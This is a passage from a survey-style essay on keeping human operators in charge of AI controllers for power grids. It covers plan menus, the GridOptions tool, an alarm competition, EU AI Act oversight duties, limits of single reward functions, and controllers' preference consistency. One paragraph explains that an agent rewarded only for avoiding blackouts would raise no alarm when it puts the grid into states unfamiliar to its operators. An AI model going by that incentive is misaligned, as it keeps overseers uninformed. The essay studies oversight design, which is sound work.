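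An operator who distrusts the wind forecast might choose B for its margin. Another who expects a storm might choose A, so that the grid is close to its normal state if something breaks. Neither has to say how many hours in the reference topology are worth a percentage point of margin.

### Finding every trade-off

The options offered to an operator can be no better than the plans the search finds. On the day that Groeneveld and colleagues studied, each hour had at least 19,590 possible topologies, which allows more than $10^{100}$ daily plans. Their algorithm avoids listing them all by grouping consecutive hours with the same topology into blocks. A day contains only 300 possible blocks, and there are 44,552 ways to divide it into blocks with at most five switches between topologies.

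For each block $B$, the algorithm finds the lowest loading that a single topology can guarantee throughout:

$$LF_1(B) = \min_{g}\, \max_{t \in B}\, LF_1(g, t)$$

If one topology gives loadings of 90% and 104% over a two-hour block and another gives 96% and 97%, the algorithm picks the second. It then combines the blocks into whole days and discards every dominated result. This finds the complete Pareto front within set limits on depth and switching.

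The test used real data from part of the Dutch grid on a very congested day, when the reference topology would have reached a worst-case loading of 144%. Once the line loadings were available, the algorithm found 83 distinct trade-offs in less than three minutes. The safest plans kept the worst loading to about 80%, but they needed a depth of three and five switches. Every plan that stayed below 100% spent all 24 hours away from the reference topology, so operators could see that a brief intervention at peak times would not have been enough that day.

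Groeneveld and colleagues also tried an evolutionary search, which repeatedly combines plans, alters them at random and keeps the best. With 30 minutes of computing time, the best version found nine of the 83 trade-offs and no plan below 100%. The exact algorithm had found such plans at a depth of two, and others with a single switch. An operator who saw only the evolutionary menu could have concluded that switching would not solve the problem and unnecessarily paid power stations to change their output. The test covered only one day, but it shows that a varied-looking menu can lack the options an operator most needs.

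Even the plans on the complete front are only candidates, because a loading below 100% in a simplified flow model does not guarantee acceptable voltage or stability. Westerbeck and colleagues built a tool that searches with a similar simplified model and then checks promising plans with a full one. On one of their two test grids, only 16.9% of the candidates passed this check. Many failed because the full calculation did not reach a solution, which may have indicated voltage collapse. About a quarter failed because the overloads were worse than the simplified model had predicted. The German research project *InnOpTEM* likewise concluded that operators still need to check proposed topologies extensively, including for busbar faults and short-circuit currents.

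The plans that did pass the full check on that grid are a good argument for giving operators a menu. Without switching, the overloads after outages added up to 2,637 MW. The best plan cut this to 905 MW by disconnecting two lines and splitting two substations. Another cut it to 918 MW by disconnecting two lines without splitting any substations. Westerbeck and colleagues note that the 13 MW difference barely exceeds typical forecast errors, and they expect operators to prefer the simpler plan. An optimiser that minimised only overloads would have picked the complicated one. To keep simple plans on the menu, their search compares each plan only with others that need the same amount of switching. Operational planners at two European grid companies are now evaluating the tool.

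### GridOptions in the control room

TenneT has put into practice a tool that gives grid operators a menu of plans. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) describes the software, which covers nine substations in a congested part of the Dutch 110 kV grid. It tries many weightings of its objectives and finds the best plans for each. It then groups the plans by the substations they use and picks representatives from each group, leaving about 20 to 30 plans. These are checked with a full power-flow calculation, and the operator sees them in a table with overloaded hours in yellow or red.

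Operators must thoroughly understand an unfamiliar plan before applying it, and Viebahn and colleagues worried that a new set of plans every day would overload them. The calculations were also slow. The first version TenneT put into use therefore gave operators a fixed shortlist, which the software tests against each new day's forecast. The developers update the list less often, for example monthly, after evaluating new plans with the operators.

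This is a sensible way to protect familiarity without putting it into a formula, although the shortlist may not include the best plan for an unusual day. Even so, the tool often found simple plans that cut the loading of congested lines by 10–20%, and its proposals were significantly better than the plans operators often considered. Viebahn and colleagues left a detailed analysis of many congested days to a later article, so these figures don't show how much operators gain from the tool in a typical month.

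Leyli-abadi and colleagues reported in 2025 that a control room was using GridOptions and that people still made and carried out every decision. They would like operators to be able to enter their own plans and compare them with the tool's. They also suggest an alert when the tool recommends something operators have not seen before.

### Learning to produce a menu

Reinforcement learning can produce menus of plans faster. In *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control*, El Manyari, Fuxjäger and colleagues (2025) trained agents on 50 days of TenneT data. A trained agent proposes a topology for each hour of a new day. A planner then looks for the best plan with one switch, the best with two, and so on, and discards the dominated ones. The process takes four to seven minutes.

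The researchers counted a day as solved if at least one plan kept the worst N-1 loading below 100% in a simplified flow model. Their methods solved all 31 test days from the same period as the training data, and more than 75% of 181 later days. The methods did better than a set of fixed plans based on operators' practice, but their lower success rate on later days is a concern for a grid whose flows are changing.

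This menu is narrower than TenneT's four criteria because it covers only loading and the number of switches. It also depends on a written reward, since the operator chooses among plans built from the topologies that reward favours. In one version, the designers gave a weight of 0.7 to how many hours a topology would stay secure and 0.15 to each of two measures of loading.

Some earlier software gave operators an adjustable setting instead of a list. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023) let the operator set a number $\alpha$ from 0 (redispatch only) to 1 (switching only). They tested five settings on about 245 congested days in a simulated grid. The table gives congestion as a share of what would occur with no action, and switching and redispatch each as a share of its highest value across the settings.

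| Setting of $\alpha$ | Remaining congestion | Switching | Redispatch |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.68% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.48% | 2.8% | 95.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.39% | 56.6% | 20.4% |
| 0.75 | 0.37% | 84.6% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 5.20% | 100% | 0% |

Moving the dial from 0.25 to 0.5 cuts redispatch by almost four fifths and increases switching twentyfold. An operator couldn't guess these effects from the number alone, so it helps to show the plans each setting produces.

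A useful menu would also show how well each plan works if the forecast is wrong. Fuxjäger and colleagues made switching-only plans and then changed the wind output. More than 75% of the switching actions still reduced congestion, but a few made it much worse than doing nothing. Two plans with the same scores on TenneT's four criteria could differ greatly in how much a forecast error affects them.

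### An agent that calls for help

Operators can't compare menus all day, so another approach lets the agent run the grid and warn them when it predicts that it will fail. Marot and colleagues tested this in a 2021 competition that modelled the operator's attention as a budget. Each alarm uses some of the budget, and an agent without enough left can't raise one. After using the whole budget, it has to wait 16 hours before it can raise another. An agent that raises an alarm at every overload may therefore be unable to warn the operator of a coming blackout.

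If the grid survives the run, the agent gets the full 100 alarm points. If the grid fails without a valid alarm, the agent loses 200 points. If it fails $m$ minutes after a valid alarm, the score is

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{|35 - m|}{25}\right) F$$

where $F$ is 1 if the alarm named the right one of three areas of the grid and 0.67 if it did not. Suppose the alarm comes 45 minutes before the failure. It is 10 minutes away from the ideal 35, so the bracket is $1 - 10/25 = 0.6$ and the agent earns 60 points. If it named the wrong area, it earns about 40. The alarm score made up 30% of the total and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

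About 100 people took part. The two best agents each kept the grid running through 16 of 24 week-long scenarios. The winner gave a valid alarm in five of its eight failures, and the runner-up in four. Most of the missed alarms came too late, often just after the loss of an important line. Some well-timed alarms named the wrong area, and others were well timed partly because the agent had no budget left to send a later one. The winner used its budget more carefully, sending 0.63 alarms a day while the runner-up sent 0.78. Marot and colleagues concluded that neither agent was trustworthy enough yet.

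They also found that a more capable agent can be harder to equip with alarms. They tested the same simple alarm rule on an agent that never acted and on one that searched for remedies. The rule warned of 14 out of 24 failures for the passive agent but only 10 for the active one, because it raised alarms about problems the active agent could solve. Adding a simulation of likely line losses raised these figures to 21 and 13. The failures that remain after an agent has dealt with the easy problems tend to be complicated, and operators most need warning of these.

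No operators responded to the alarms, so the competition measured when agents raised them, not whether a person could have saved the grid. An agent had no reason to raise an alarm about anything except a blackout. It could put five substations into states its operators had never seen, and as long as it predicted that the grid would survive, its best choice was to raise no alarm. For alarms to protect preferences that the reward function leaves out, an agent would also have to raise one when its plan is unfamiliar to its operators.

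Annual competitions continued until 2023, according to Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*. Their agent survives 98.43% of time steps on a small grid with 14 substations, and it did best with a reward that depended only on survival. Better survival means fewer emergencies, but operators still need good warnings. Marot and colleagues point out that people who supervise very reliable automation can lose track of what it is doing and then have to take over without knowing where the problem is.

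### Human oversight in law

In the European Union, some of this will become a legal duty. The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the running of certain critical infrastructure, including the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

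An amendment now in force has postponed these human-oversight duties for high-risk systems of this kind from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The duties themselves have not changed (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), legal scholar Raposo argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only given itself more time.

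The European Commission also offers a self-assessment list for trustworthy AI, which covers human oversight. Leyli-abadi and colleagues propose turning its questions into design requirements, but they say that such frameworks still need adapting to critical systems. In 2025 they wrote that GridOptions had yet to undergo a full risk assessment, including what the AI Act would require of it.

The Act does not require an agent to offer operators a menu of plans. An agent that acts alone could probably comply if trained staff can follow what it does, overrule it and stop it safely. The operators of DeepMind and Trane's cooling system could hand over control and take it back with a switch, but they did not choose each action. The Act lets operators veto a plan they recognise as bad, but it does not ensure that anyone shows them a better one.

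### Decisions that are too fast for people

Critics object that many decisions leave no time for a person to choose. A tokamak's controller has to adjust its coils far faster than anyone could read a menu of options. Even on a power grid, where overloads often develop over minutes, the alarm competition gave no credit for warnings that came less than ten minutes ahead, because an operator could not study the problem in time.

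Faster software can shorten the wait for suggestions, but the operator still needs time to evaluate them. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) demonstrated an assistant that suggests remedies in less than a second and leaves the decision to the operator. By contrast, *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that GridOptions' long computing time limited it to planning for the next day.

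A better reply is to let operators choose in advance, when they have time to think. Grid operators can choose tomorrow's switching plan this evening, and a fusion team can compare several planned shutdowns before an experiment begins. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a similar division of labour for highly automated systems, in which operators direct simple automatic functions they understand, and can take back detailed control after a fault. This works for foreseen situations, but in a sudden, unforeseen emergency the agent has to act on whatever its designers gave it, so it still needs good constraints and a backup controller.

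### What the menu leaves out

Another objection is that the designers of a menu have already made many of the choices it seems to offer. TenneT's criteria illustrate this. The 2024 description of GridOptions lists five objectives, including the loading before any outage and the amount of switching between one topology and the next. The 2026 study uses four, dropping both of these and adding the hours away from the reference topology. It leaves out the amount of switching because the exact algorithm would need a redesign to handle it, although Groeneveld and colleagues say TenneT considers switching important. They also note that none of the four criteria measures the risk of failing to meet demand.

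A missing criterion can remove a plan from the menu. In the invented example, plan A dominates plan C, so an operator would never see C. But if a crew is due to work in the substation that A splits, C may be the better plan. The operator could reject A but couldn't choose C, because the software would have already discarded it.

Supporters can answer that software can show more than one plan for each trade-off. On the day that Groeneveld and colleagues studied, almost 164 million plans shared the 83 trade-offs, an average of about two million each. Many of these plans may differ in ways that matter to an operator but that no criterion measures. GridOptions already selects plans that use different substations, and El Manyari and colleagues suggest generating several different plans for the same trade-off. Such variety makes an operator more likely to find a suitable plan, even though the designers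 did not know what to look for. It would not bring back plan C, which scores slightly worse than A, so a menu should also include some plans that score nearly as well as the best. Letting operators add their own plans would help too.

### Operators who simply approve

Finally, an operator may approve whatever plan the software ranks first. Their judgement then adds nothing, but they still take the blame if the plan fails. Measuring how often operators accept bad advice requires experiments, and the rate probably depends on how the software presents its options.

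A menu has some advantages over a single recommendation. If operators see that one plan has more margin and another needs less switching, they have a reason to think about the difference. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that evidence for and against each option reduces both excessive trust and excessive distrust, although they do not test this in a control room. Limiting alarms may similarly help, because people are more likely to take an alarm seriously if they get one every day or two than every few minutes.

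An operator who has to choose before the evening's deadline may well take the first plan that has no red cell. When TenneT's developers go through new plans with operators before adding them to the shortlist, they have more time to ask what a plan would do to a particular substation or how to reverse it. If nobody raises a problem then, an operator is less likely to notice it when choosing a plan that evening.

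## Can one reward number express margins and recovery paths?

Designers often give operators a menu of plans because they can't find weights that capture what the operators want. Such weights may exist but be hard to find, or they may not exist. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, according to which "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single number. If this is true, a designer who fails to express a safety margin or a recovery path hasn't yet found the right reward. Otherwise, some preferences will always need something else, such as a constraint or the operator's own choice.

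Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove three theorems about preferences that an ordinary reward cannot express. Ordinary rewards are *Markovian*, meaning they depend only on the present state and action. Skalse and Abate count a reward as expressing a task only if it ranks all policies as the task does. Training on a complex system rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also correctly rank the mediocre policies that training may produce.

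### Combining several objectives

Suppose a grid company scores savings, margin and switching with separate rewards $R_1, \dots, R_k$, and $J_i(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ on $R_i$. The company then needs a rule that ranks policies by these returns. Skalse and Abate prove that if any single reward gives the same ranking as the rule, then a weighted sum does:

$$R(s, a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, R_i(s, a)$$

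This holds because an expected return is itself a weighted count. If $m_\pi(s, a)$ is the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later times discounted, then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s, a} R(s, a)\, m_\pi(s, a)$$

In this formula, the value of one count does not depend on the others. If a rule uses only $J_1, \dots, J_k$, one reward can therefore reproduce it only if the rule combines them linearly.

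Many sensible rules are not linear. A priority rule ranks policies by blackouts and uses cost only to break ties. A worst-case rule ranks policies by their lowest score. A threshold rule maximises savings once the average margin is large enough. No single reward reproduces any of these rankings, except in trivial cases such as a threshold that every policy meets.

The smooth minimum that fusion engineers use is still an ordinary reward, because it combines the scores within each step before they are added up across steps. If a controller alternates between good plasma shape with poor current and poor shape with good current, its average scores for shape and current may be equal, but its smooth minimum is low at every step. The engineers probably want it to score low, because a plasma can fail in an instant.

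### Three plans for a day

In an invented example, an operator chooses one of three daily plans, scored on savings and margin.

| Plan | Savings | Margin | Equal weights | Lower score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

An operator who wants some of both savings and margin would choose plan B, but a weighted sum of the two never ranks B first. Let $w$ be the weight on savings and $1 - w$ the weight on margin, with neither weight negative. Plan A is worth $10w$, plan C is worth $10(1 - w)$ and plan B is always worth 4. At least one of the weights is 0.5 or more, so A or C is always worth at least 5, which is more than B.

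Defenders of weighted sums can reply that plan B should lose. An agent that flips a coin each morning between A and C averages 5 on both scores, which beats B on both, so B is not on the Pareto front of average scores. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves more generally that if policies may randomise, linear weights can reach every policy on that front.

Yet under the coin flip, the grid has no margin half the time and a large surplus the rest. Averages suit savings, because money saved on Monday can be spent on Tuesday, but surplus margin on one day can't protect the grid from a fault on the next. An operator who has to answer for each day has good reason to prefer B.

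A constraint solves this only if it applies to each day. If the agent has to keep only the *average* margin at 4 or more, it does best by choosing A on 60% of days and C on 40%, which saves 6 on average. If every day must have a margin of at least 4, the agent can't choose A, and B saves the most.

A single reward can also select B if it scores the day as a whole. If the reward is the lower of the day's two scores, B gets 4 points and the coin flip gets none. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only rules that use just the averages. But if the agent makes its decisions hour by hour, the state has to include the day's savings and margin so far.

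How much this matters depends on the shape of the trade-offs. In a standard test problem, *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) found that 11 sets of linear weights missed solutions where the front of best trade-offs curved inwards. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) succeeded most consistently on such fronts with a rule that focuses on the objective furthest from its ideal value. But on a simulated running robot, *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a similar rule scored almost a fifth lower than linear weights on both of the paper's measures.

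Nonlinear rules are also harder to train with. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) explains that the standard learning equations assume rewards add up over time, but scores combined by a nonlinear rule don't. But *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that for a broad class of these rules, the amount of data an agent needs grows no faster with the required accuracy than it does for an ordinary reward.

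### Aversion to rare disasters

Operators may prefer a steady result to a gamble with a better average. Skalse and Abate give the example of a guaranteed 5 points versus a 50% chance of 11 and a 50% chance of nothing. The gamble averages 5.5, but many people would take the 5. Economists model this caution by applying a concave function, which flattens as it rises, to the total. With a square root, the guaranteed 5 is worth 2.24 and the gamble is worth 1.66 on average.

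A designer might hope to write a second reward whose return is always the square root of the first. Skalse and Abate prove that this is impossible when the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it almost always is in practice. If two rewards rank every conceivable run $\xi$ in the same order, their returns must satisfy

$$G_1(\xi) = b\,G_2(\xi) + a, \qquad b > 0$$

The second return is then the first on a different scale, so it ranks gambles the same way. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already gained, which a Markovian reward ignores. The proof uses sequences that mix two kinds of step. With a discount factor of at least 0.5, these sequences can give any return between that of repeating only one kind and that of repeating only the other. They produce enough ties to determine how much each step is worth relative to any other.

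Designers can still make an agent give up more to avoid a disaster by raising the penalty, say from 1,000 to 10,000 points for a blackout, and for many operators this may be enough. But a fixed penalty can't express harm that grows with each repetition. Suppose the damage to equipment grows with the square of the number of overloads in a month, so that one overload does 1 unit of damage and two do 4. One policy causes one overload every month, while another causes none in half the months and two in the rest. Leaving discounting aside, a fixed penalty per overload ranks the policies equally, although the second does twice as much damage on average.

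### The ability to return

The instruction "Always be able to return to the reference topology" concerns what an agent could do, whether or not it ever does so. Skalse and Abate call such tasks *modal* and express them with a reward $R^{\Diamond}(s, a, \tau)$ that also depends on the transition function $\tau$, which describes how the environment responds to actions. For example, the agent might lose a point whenever it enters a state from which it can't return to the reference topology.

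In any one known environment, a designer can work out which states have a way back and write an ordinary reward that gives the same ranking. But no single ordinary reward works in every environment, unless the task never depended on $\tau$, because the same state can have a way back in one environment and none in another, and an ordinary reward assigns it the same number in both.

For the tank with the slow valve, a designer could penalise any level above 70 when the inflow is 20, because 70 is the highest level from which the tank can recover. If the valve stiffens as in the earlier example, that limit drops to 60, but the old reward still gives no penalty at 65, where an overflow is now certain. On a grid, taking one line out for maintenance could similarly remove the only safe way back to the reference topology.

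Skalse and Abate argue that listing the recoverable states defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which should work in environments nobody has fully described. This objection is weaker for a plant whose engineers already have a good simulator. A bigger problem for those engineers is that plants change. When the plant changes, they can correct a safety filter's model without retraining the agent, but a new reward has no effect until the agent trains on it.

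### Adding memory and reachability

For any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, there is a reward that makes it the best policy. The designer can give 0 for the policy's chosen action in each state and −1 for any other. This is little help in practice, because writing such a reward requires already knowing what to do in every state. But it shows that the theorems limit how a reward can rank policies, not which of these policies it can make best.

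Adding memory to the state is a more useful reply. If the state includes the number of overloads so far this month, the reward can subtract 1 for the first, 3 for the second and 5 for the third. The total penalty after one, two or three overloads is then 1, 4 or 9, which matches the damage in the earlier example. Safety margins often need the same treatment. TenneT judges a plan by the day's highest N-1 loading, which is not a sum over hours. But if the state records the highest loading so far, the reward can subtract each increase in that maximum. Hourly loadings of 80%, 86%, 84% and 91% then give penalties of 80, 6, 0 and 5 points, which add up to 91.

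*Reward machines*, described in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025), organise this kind of memory into a small set of stages, and the reward depends on the current stage. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) warn in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that rewards based on the full history get much harder to learn as the history grows. A count or a running maximum adds only one number to remember, but the designer has to know which number the operator cares about.

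For recovery paths, the agent can learn an estimate of what is still possible. Skalse and Abate sketch an agent that learns two things at once: how to do its main task, and how well it could do at returning to the start. It can learn about returning without actually going back each time. Its reward for entering state $s'$ is then

$$R(s, a, s') \cdot \tanh\big(V_{\text{return}}(s')\big)$$

where $V_{\text{return}}$ is its estimated value of trying to return. This value is zero if there is no way back, so the agent earns nothing there.

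Skalse and Abate have not implemented this method, and on some plants the formula would do the opposite of what is intended. For DeepMind's cooling agent, for example, every reward was negative. Multiplying a negative reward by zero removes the loss, which would make states with no way back attractive to the agent. A designer would have to subtract a penalty instead.

Skalse and Abate do use subtraction for another instruction, which is to avoid states from which the agent could quickly reach an unsafe one. The penalty is the value of heading for an unsafe state as fast as possible, with a discount factor of 0.7. Counting only the first arrival, the penalty is 1 if the unsafe state is one step away, 0.49 if it is three steps away and 0.04 if it is ten. This gives operators a safety margin measured in time, but like penalties on lost options, it is limited by the agent's knowledge of what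 can happen.

### When a single reward is enough

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) proves that a Markovian reward can express a set of preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. The result allows the discount factor to vary from step to step. The table lists each condition and describes an operator whose preferences would violate it.

| Condition | What it requires | An operator who breaks it |
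|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two prospects, the operator prefers one or is indifferent | Cannot compare a familiar, riskier state with a strange, safer one |
| Transitivity | Preferences do not go round in a circle | Prefers A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option does not change which is better | Only requires average overloads to stay within a budget |
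| Continuity | Some mixture of the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one | Would accept no chance of a blackout, however small, for any saving |
| Temporal indifference | Adding the same first step to two runs only scales the difference between them | Minds a second overload more because of the first |

Independence is the least obvious. Suppose the average overload must not exceed 1 MW. Plan D saves 5 points with an overload of 1 MW, and plan E saves 9 with 2 MW, so only D is allowed. Now suppose the grid is shut for maintenance on half of all days, and those days have no savings and no overload. Plan D then averages 2.5 points and 0.5 MW, and plan E averages 4.5 points and 1 MW. Both plans are now allowed and E is better, although nothing about the working days has changed.

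An operator might decide on reflection that some of these violations are mistakes. Someone who refused to trade any chance of a blackout for money would spend without limit to remove all remaining risk. But operators who follow the N-1 rule accept some risk that two components will fail together, so a very high price on blackouts may describe their preferences better than an absolute priority. Operators who want strict priorities can use an ordered list of rewards, in which each reward only breaks ties in those before it. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that dropping continuity leads to such lists, and that the best policies for them keep many convenient properties that constrained problems lose.

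Incomplete preferences are harder to dismiss. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who writes a Markovian reward assumes that all the goals are comparable. If an operator can't compare familiarity with margin, a designer may have no correct weighting to find.

Abel and colleagues found other limits by asking which sets of acceptable policies a reward can single out. One set they consider is "always move in the same direction", where any direction will do. If always going north and always going east are both optimal, so is a mixture of the two. Likewise, an operator may accept either of two remedies for overloads, as long as the agent uses the same one everywhere. Bowling and colleagues reply that such preferences violate temporal indifference, and that adding information to the state can fix this. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient procedure that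 either finds a suitable reward or proves that none exists, but it needs a complete description of a finite environment. Even if a suitable reward exists for each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them.

### Consequences for learned rewards

According to *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), most methods that learn from operators' comparisons also fit a single Markovian reward. If such a reward can't express the operators' preferences, collecting more comparisons will not correct the error.

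Suppose an operator choosing among the three daily plans always prefers B to A and B to C, and a program is fitted to these choices with one weight on savings and one on margin. Positive weights can explain at most one of the two choices. If negative weights are allowed, a weight of −1 on each explains both, because B then scores −8 while A and C score −10. But these weights imply that the operator dislikes both savings and margin, so the program would recommend a plan with neither.

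A neural network could learn the real preference by scoring the whole day, but if it scores each hour separately, its input must include what has happened so far that day. Designers who learn rewards from operators therefore have to choose how the reward accounts for earlier hours, just as those who write rewards by hand do.

### Measured losses

The theorems prove that a single reward can't reproduce certain rankings exactly, but Skalse and Abate leave open how much an agent could lose by using the best approximation. Two recent studies of heating and cooling measured something close to this loss by comparing weighted penalties with limits on room temperature.

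In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) used a simulator of commercial buildings. They first tested a controller that calculates its actions from a model. Using this controller separates the effect of the chosen objective from any difficulty in learning. The scores combine discomfort, energy cost and emissions, with lower scores being better.

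| Treatment of comfort | 30 training scenarios | 48 unseen buildings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hard limit | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty weight 100,000 | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty weight 10,000 | 8.48 | 11.49 |
| Penalty weight 3,000 | 9.14 | 52.97 |
| Penalty weight 1,000 | 142.2 | 630.9 |

A penalty matched the hard limit once its weight reached the *shadow price*, the extra cost of meeting the requirement slightly better, which differs between buildings. The weight that did best in training was therefore 3.9% worse than the hard limit on unseen buildings, and a weight of 3,000 went from slightly worse in training to almost five times as bad. This supports using constraints when designers don't know exactly where an agent will work.

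Chen and colleagues then trained reinforcement learning agents. The fixed weight on comfort was about four times the shadow price, so the reward expressed the requirement and its optimal policy would have kept the rooms comfortable, but the agents never learned that policy. Agents trained with a Lagrangian weight that rose during training had less than a tenth as much discomfort after three million steps, though there were only two runs of each kind at that length.

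In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) found that a hard comfort limit in a simulated house behaved like a very large weight on comfort. The hard limit used more energy than the largest weight in their main test, by 7% in a planning controller and about 30% in learned ones, and reduced comfort violations by 11–43%. A single reward therefore seems to lose little when expressing a simple temperature limit, if the weight on comfort is high enough and the agent can learn from the reward.

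Neither study tested a recovery path, a strict priority or harm that accumulates, which are the cases where the theorems matter most. A better test would train one agent on the best single reward its designers can write and another on the full objective, then have operators rank the results. It should also change the plant after training, for example by stiffening a valve or removing a line. A simpler first step, which requires no training, would use the complete list of 83 trade-offs that TenneT's planners already have for one congested day. A short program could count how many of them would be selected by at least one set of weights.

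## How reliable a guide are operators?

An agent that learns from operators depends on their preferences being stable and worth following, and so does a tool that leaves the choice to them. The best evidence on stability comes from air traffic control, where researchers can replay a situation without the controller recognising it.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Controllers of high-altitude traffic must keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. When two aircraft are on course to come closer than that, controllers can usually separate them safely in several ways. In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin (2017) asked whether controllers accept automated advice more readily when it matches their own way of solving a conflict, which he calls strategic conformance.

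Sixteen air traffic controllers from Shannon, in Ireland, first solved conflicts by hand in a simulator. Each of four traffic situations appeared four times, rotated and with new waypoint names. Two weeks later the controllers met the same situations again, this time with advice they believed came from an automated system. Half the advice was based on the controller's own earlier solutions and half on a colleague's different but workable ones. The controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each piece of advice, and said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

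The controllers accepted 75% of their own solutions and 57% of their colleagues', so they have individual preferences that last for weeks. They also rejected 64 of their 256 own solutions, but not necessarily because their preferences had changed. Some of the "own" solutions were averages of what a controller had done over several attempts, and the controllers may have found better solutions since or disliked taking advice.

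Westin, Borst and Hilburn looked for the cause in a 2015 follow-up, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. They gave 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, the same right-angle conflict four times. Only three turned the same aircraft to the right every time, but 11 consistently sent the aircraft they turned either behind the other (seven controllers) or in front of it (four). All five experienced controllers were consistent in this, though they disagreed about which was better.

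An agent learning from such operators should therefore learn their general strategy and ignore much of the detail. It should also treat their stated preferences with caution. Seven controllers always produced a solution in which aircraft A went behind aircraft B. In a questionnaire afterwards, nobody said they would prefer that, and four said they would send B behind A.

Random inconsistency is fairly easy to deal with. Suppose an operator picks the plan they really prefer with probability $p$ each time. Two answers to the same question then agree with probability

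$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If an operator gives the same answer 75% of the time when asked again, the probability $p$ that a single answer picks the plan they prefer is about 0.85. Asking three times and taking the majority answer raises this to 0.94. But repetition doesn't help when the preference depends on the situation or when experts disagree.

### Margins and disagreement between experts

Air traffic controllers leave a safety margin between aircraft, and its size varies more than a log of their past decisions might suggest. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues recorded 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden as each solved 36 conflicts by hand. Weeks later, the controllers received advice based on their own solutions, the group's solutions, or an optimiser that ignored their preferences. They could adjust the advice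 before carrying it out. The table shows their average change to the separation distance in one scenario at each site.

| Source of the advice | Change in Italy (nautical miles) | Change in Sweden (nautical miles) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Controller's own solutions | 1.62 | 0.70 |
| Group's solutions | 1.52 | 1.45 |
| Optimiser | 0.54 | 2.02 |

In this scenario, the Italian controllers agreed more with the optimiser than with advice modelled on themselves. The optimiser acted early, needed a turn of only about 15 degrees and left 6.6 miles between the aircraft. That distance was less than the target in most of the controllers' own models. In Sweden, the optimiser acted late and aimed for 10.7 miles. In a second Swedish scenario with a similar target, controllers tended to reduce the distance.

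An agent that inferred a fixed margin from the Italian controllers' manual work would probably have kept aircraft further apart than the controllers wanted. The evidence is inconclusive because each personal model was based on only six solutions per situation and may have imitated its controller badly. However, controllers whose usual margin was close to the optimiser's generally responded better to its advice. Westin and colleagues suggest letting each controller adjust the margin within a system that optimises everything else.

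Disagreement between experts can also be informative. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) notes that expertise varies with experience, sector and regional practice. It proposes showing controllers an agent's plans and recording where they would prefer another strategy, under what conditions and why. This is better than averaging their answers, because if half of the experts would turn an aircraft 20 degrees left and half would turn it 20 degrees right, the average would send it straight into the conflict.

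### How the question changes the answer

People's answers also depend on how researchers ask. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can learn to express preferences in the form an algorithm assumes.

 

Participants compared clips of a vehicle that lost one point for each move, gained one for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching its goal. In some pairs, the vehicle earned more points in one clip but made better decisions in the other, so a participant's choice showed whether they were judging by points or by decisions.

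The researchers tried three ways of influencing that choice without changing what people wanted. Showing people the score the algorithm assumed they were using, or training them to judge by it, made their answers match it closely. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect in some settings. Training did not always carry over to a new task, possibly because it tired people.

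Operators could therefore learn to judge an agent's decisions without being swayed by lucky or unlucky results, ideally in a simulator of their own plant. But designers can't be sure what operators' answers mean unless they have tested the wording of their questions. In the 2015 Swedish study, the experienced controllers rated the same solutions as slightly safer when they believed a person had produced them.

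### Operators' knowledge and computed switching

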